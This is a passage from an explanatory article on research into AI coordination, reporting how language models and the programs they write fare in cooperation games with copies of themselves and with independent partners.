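With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it played Alice. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance of itself in the other role, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time at first, but only about half the time when they saw a dog.

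The change is partly reasonable, because a copy in Bob's place could ask what it would have done in Alice's and so work out what the light meant. But GPT-5.2 acted as if it shared a code with its copy without having one. It almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light and a guess would be worth 0 on average. Symmetry doesn't explain this failure, because Alice and Bob have different roles and any fixed code would have worked.

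Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so its copies interpreted the signal correctly. It had trouble communicating with GPT-5.2, which in one episode treated a dog as the light's natural meaning.

Newer models are not always better at recognising the problem. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never did so after brief reasoning, but did in 74% of trials after long reasoning. GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning, and its average payoff fell from 3.23 to 0.86. Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a convention that didn't exist.

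They also wrote a short instruction for agents to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention or on a role assignment that could equally well be reversed. With this instruction, both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall every time and received 5.

### Each waiting for the other

The same instruction caused trouble in a game called Brittle Bridge, where agents need to take different roles. Two agents start on the same side of a bridge and must both cross it. If they are on it together for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points, so one has to go first, but it can be either one.

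The instruction raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% of 50 episodes to 30%, although the average score improved from about −150 to −16. The scores show that the bridge had stopped collapsing. Instead, each agent waited for the other to step onto it, because both had learned to distrust the arbitrary roles that the task requires.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own experiments with this instruction. Agents often failed to commit to any target because another assignment would have been equally good.

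Copies don't always get stuck at such points. In Hayler and colleagues' Narrow Tunnel game, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must pass a spot with room for only one. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in all 50 episodes and GPT-5.2 in 49. The agents knew which end they had started from, and a blocked move lost them only a turn, so they could try again.

Hayler and colleagues based the tunnel on a July 2024 video in which two Waymo self-driving cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each apparently trying to let the other through. The video is evidence that similar machines can deadlock outside the laboratory, but the cause can't be determined from it. Two cars that give way to oncoming traffic would behave like this without predicting anything. A reported "standoff" between Waymo cars in December 2025 is even weaker evidence, because the company described minor contact during a turn, which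 doesn't show that the cars were modelling each other.

### Programs written by newer models

The most encouraging results come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without the model's help.

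Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times, in separate sessions with differently worded prompts. They compared how well a program played with itself and with programs from the model's other runs. The next table gives both averages for some of the games, and includes self-play training without a language model for comparison:

| Author of the program | Overcooked V2 | Yokai | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
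| **Self-play training** | 194 / −30 | 7.5 / 1.6 | 24.5 / 15.6 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 209 / 120 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 20.0 / 19.4 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 214 / 177 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 19.7 / 19.4 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 231 / 218 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 20.6 / 19.5 |

Each cell gives a program's score when paired with itself, then its score with an independently produced partner. The scores for Overcooked V2, a game about cooking in a shared kitchen, come from a kitchen where the cooks must establish a convention as they play. Claude Opus 5 had its largest gap between the two scores in that kitchen. In most of the other kitchens, programs by the three newest models scored almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with themselves.

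Programs written by different models also played well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Memorised solutions probably don't explain this, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens, and the programs also worked in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed.

Copies of GPT-5.2 couldn't agree on the meaning of a light, but these programs cooperate well, partly because the games let them differ from one another. In Overcooked V2, each model wrote a separate program for each cook's role. In Hanabi and Yokai, both players run the same program, but each keeps a private memory of what it has seen. Hanabi players also take turns and hold different cards. None of these games requires indistinguishable agents to choose different actions at the same moment with no history, so the results don't conflict with the impossibility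 proof.

Chirra and colleagues describe programs that took complementary roles, signalled which convention they intended to follow, noticed when a partner departed from it, and switched to another convention. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test whether a program would work with one that played differently.

How the models wrote their programs also matters. In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, earlier models wrote each program in one attempt, and the programs often clashed with independently written ones. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, testing and revision appeared essential to reliable cooperation with other programs. Model ability also mattered, since weaker models with the same tools and time limit wrote less compatible programs.

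More capable models aren't necessarily more compatible with independent partners. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to write a program that maximized its score with a copy of itself, the more capable models scored higher, but their scores also dropped more with independent partners. They were better at finding conventions that worked only with a copy, and also better at avoiding them when asked to write programs for unfamiliar partners.
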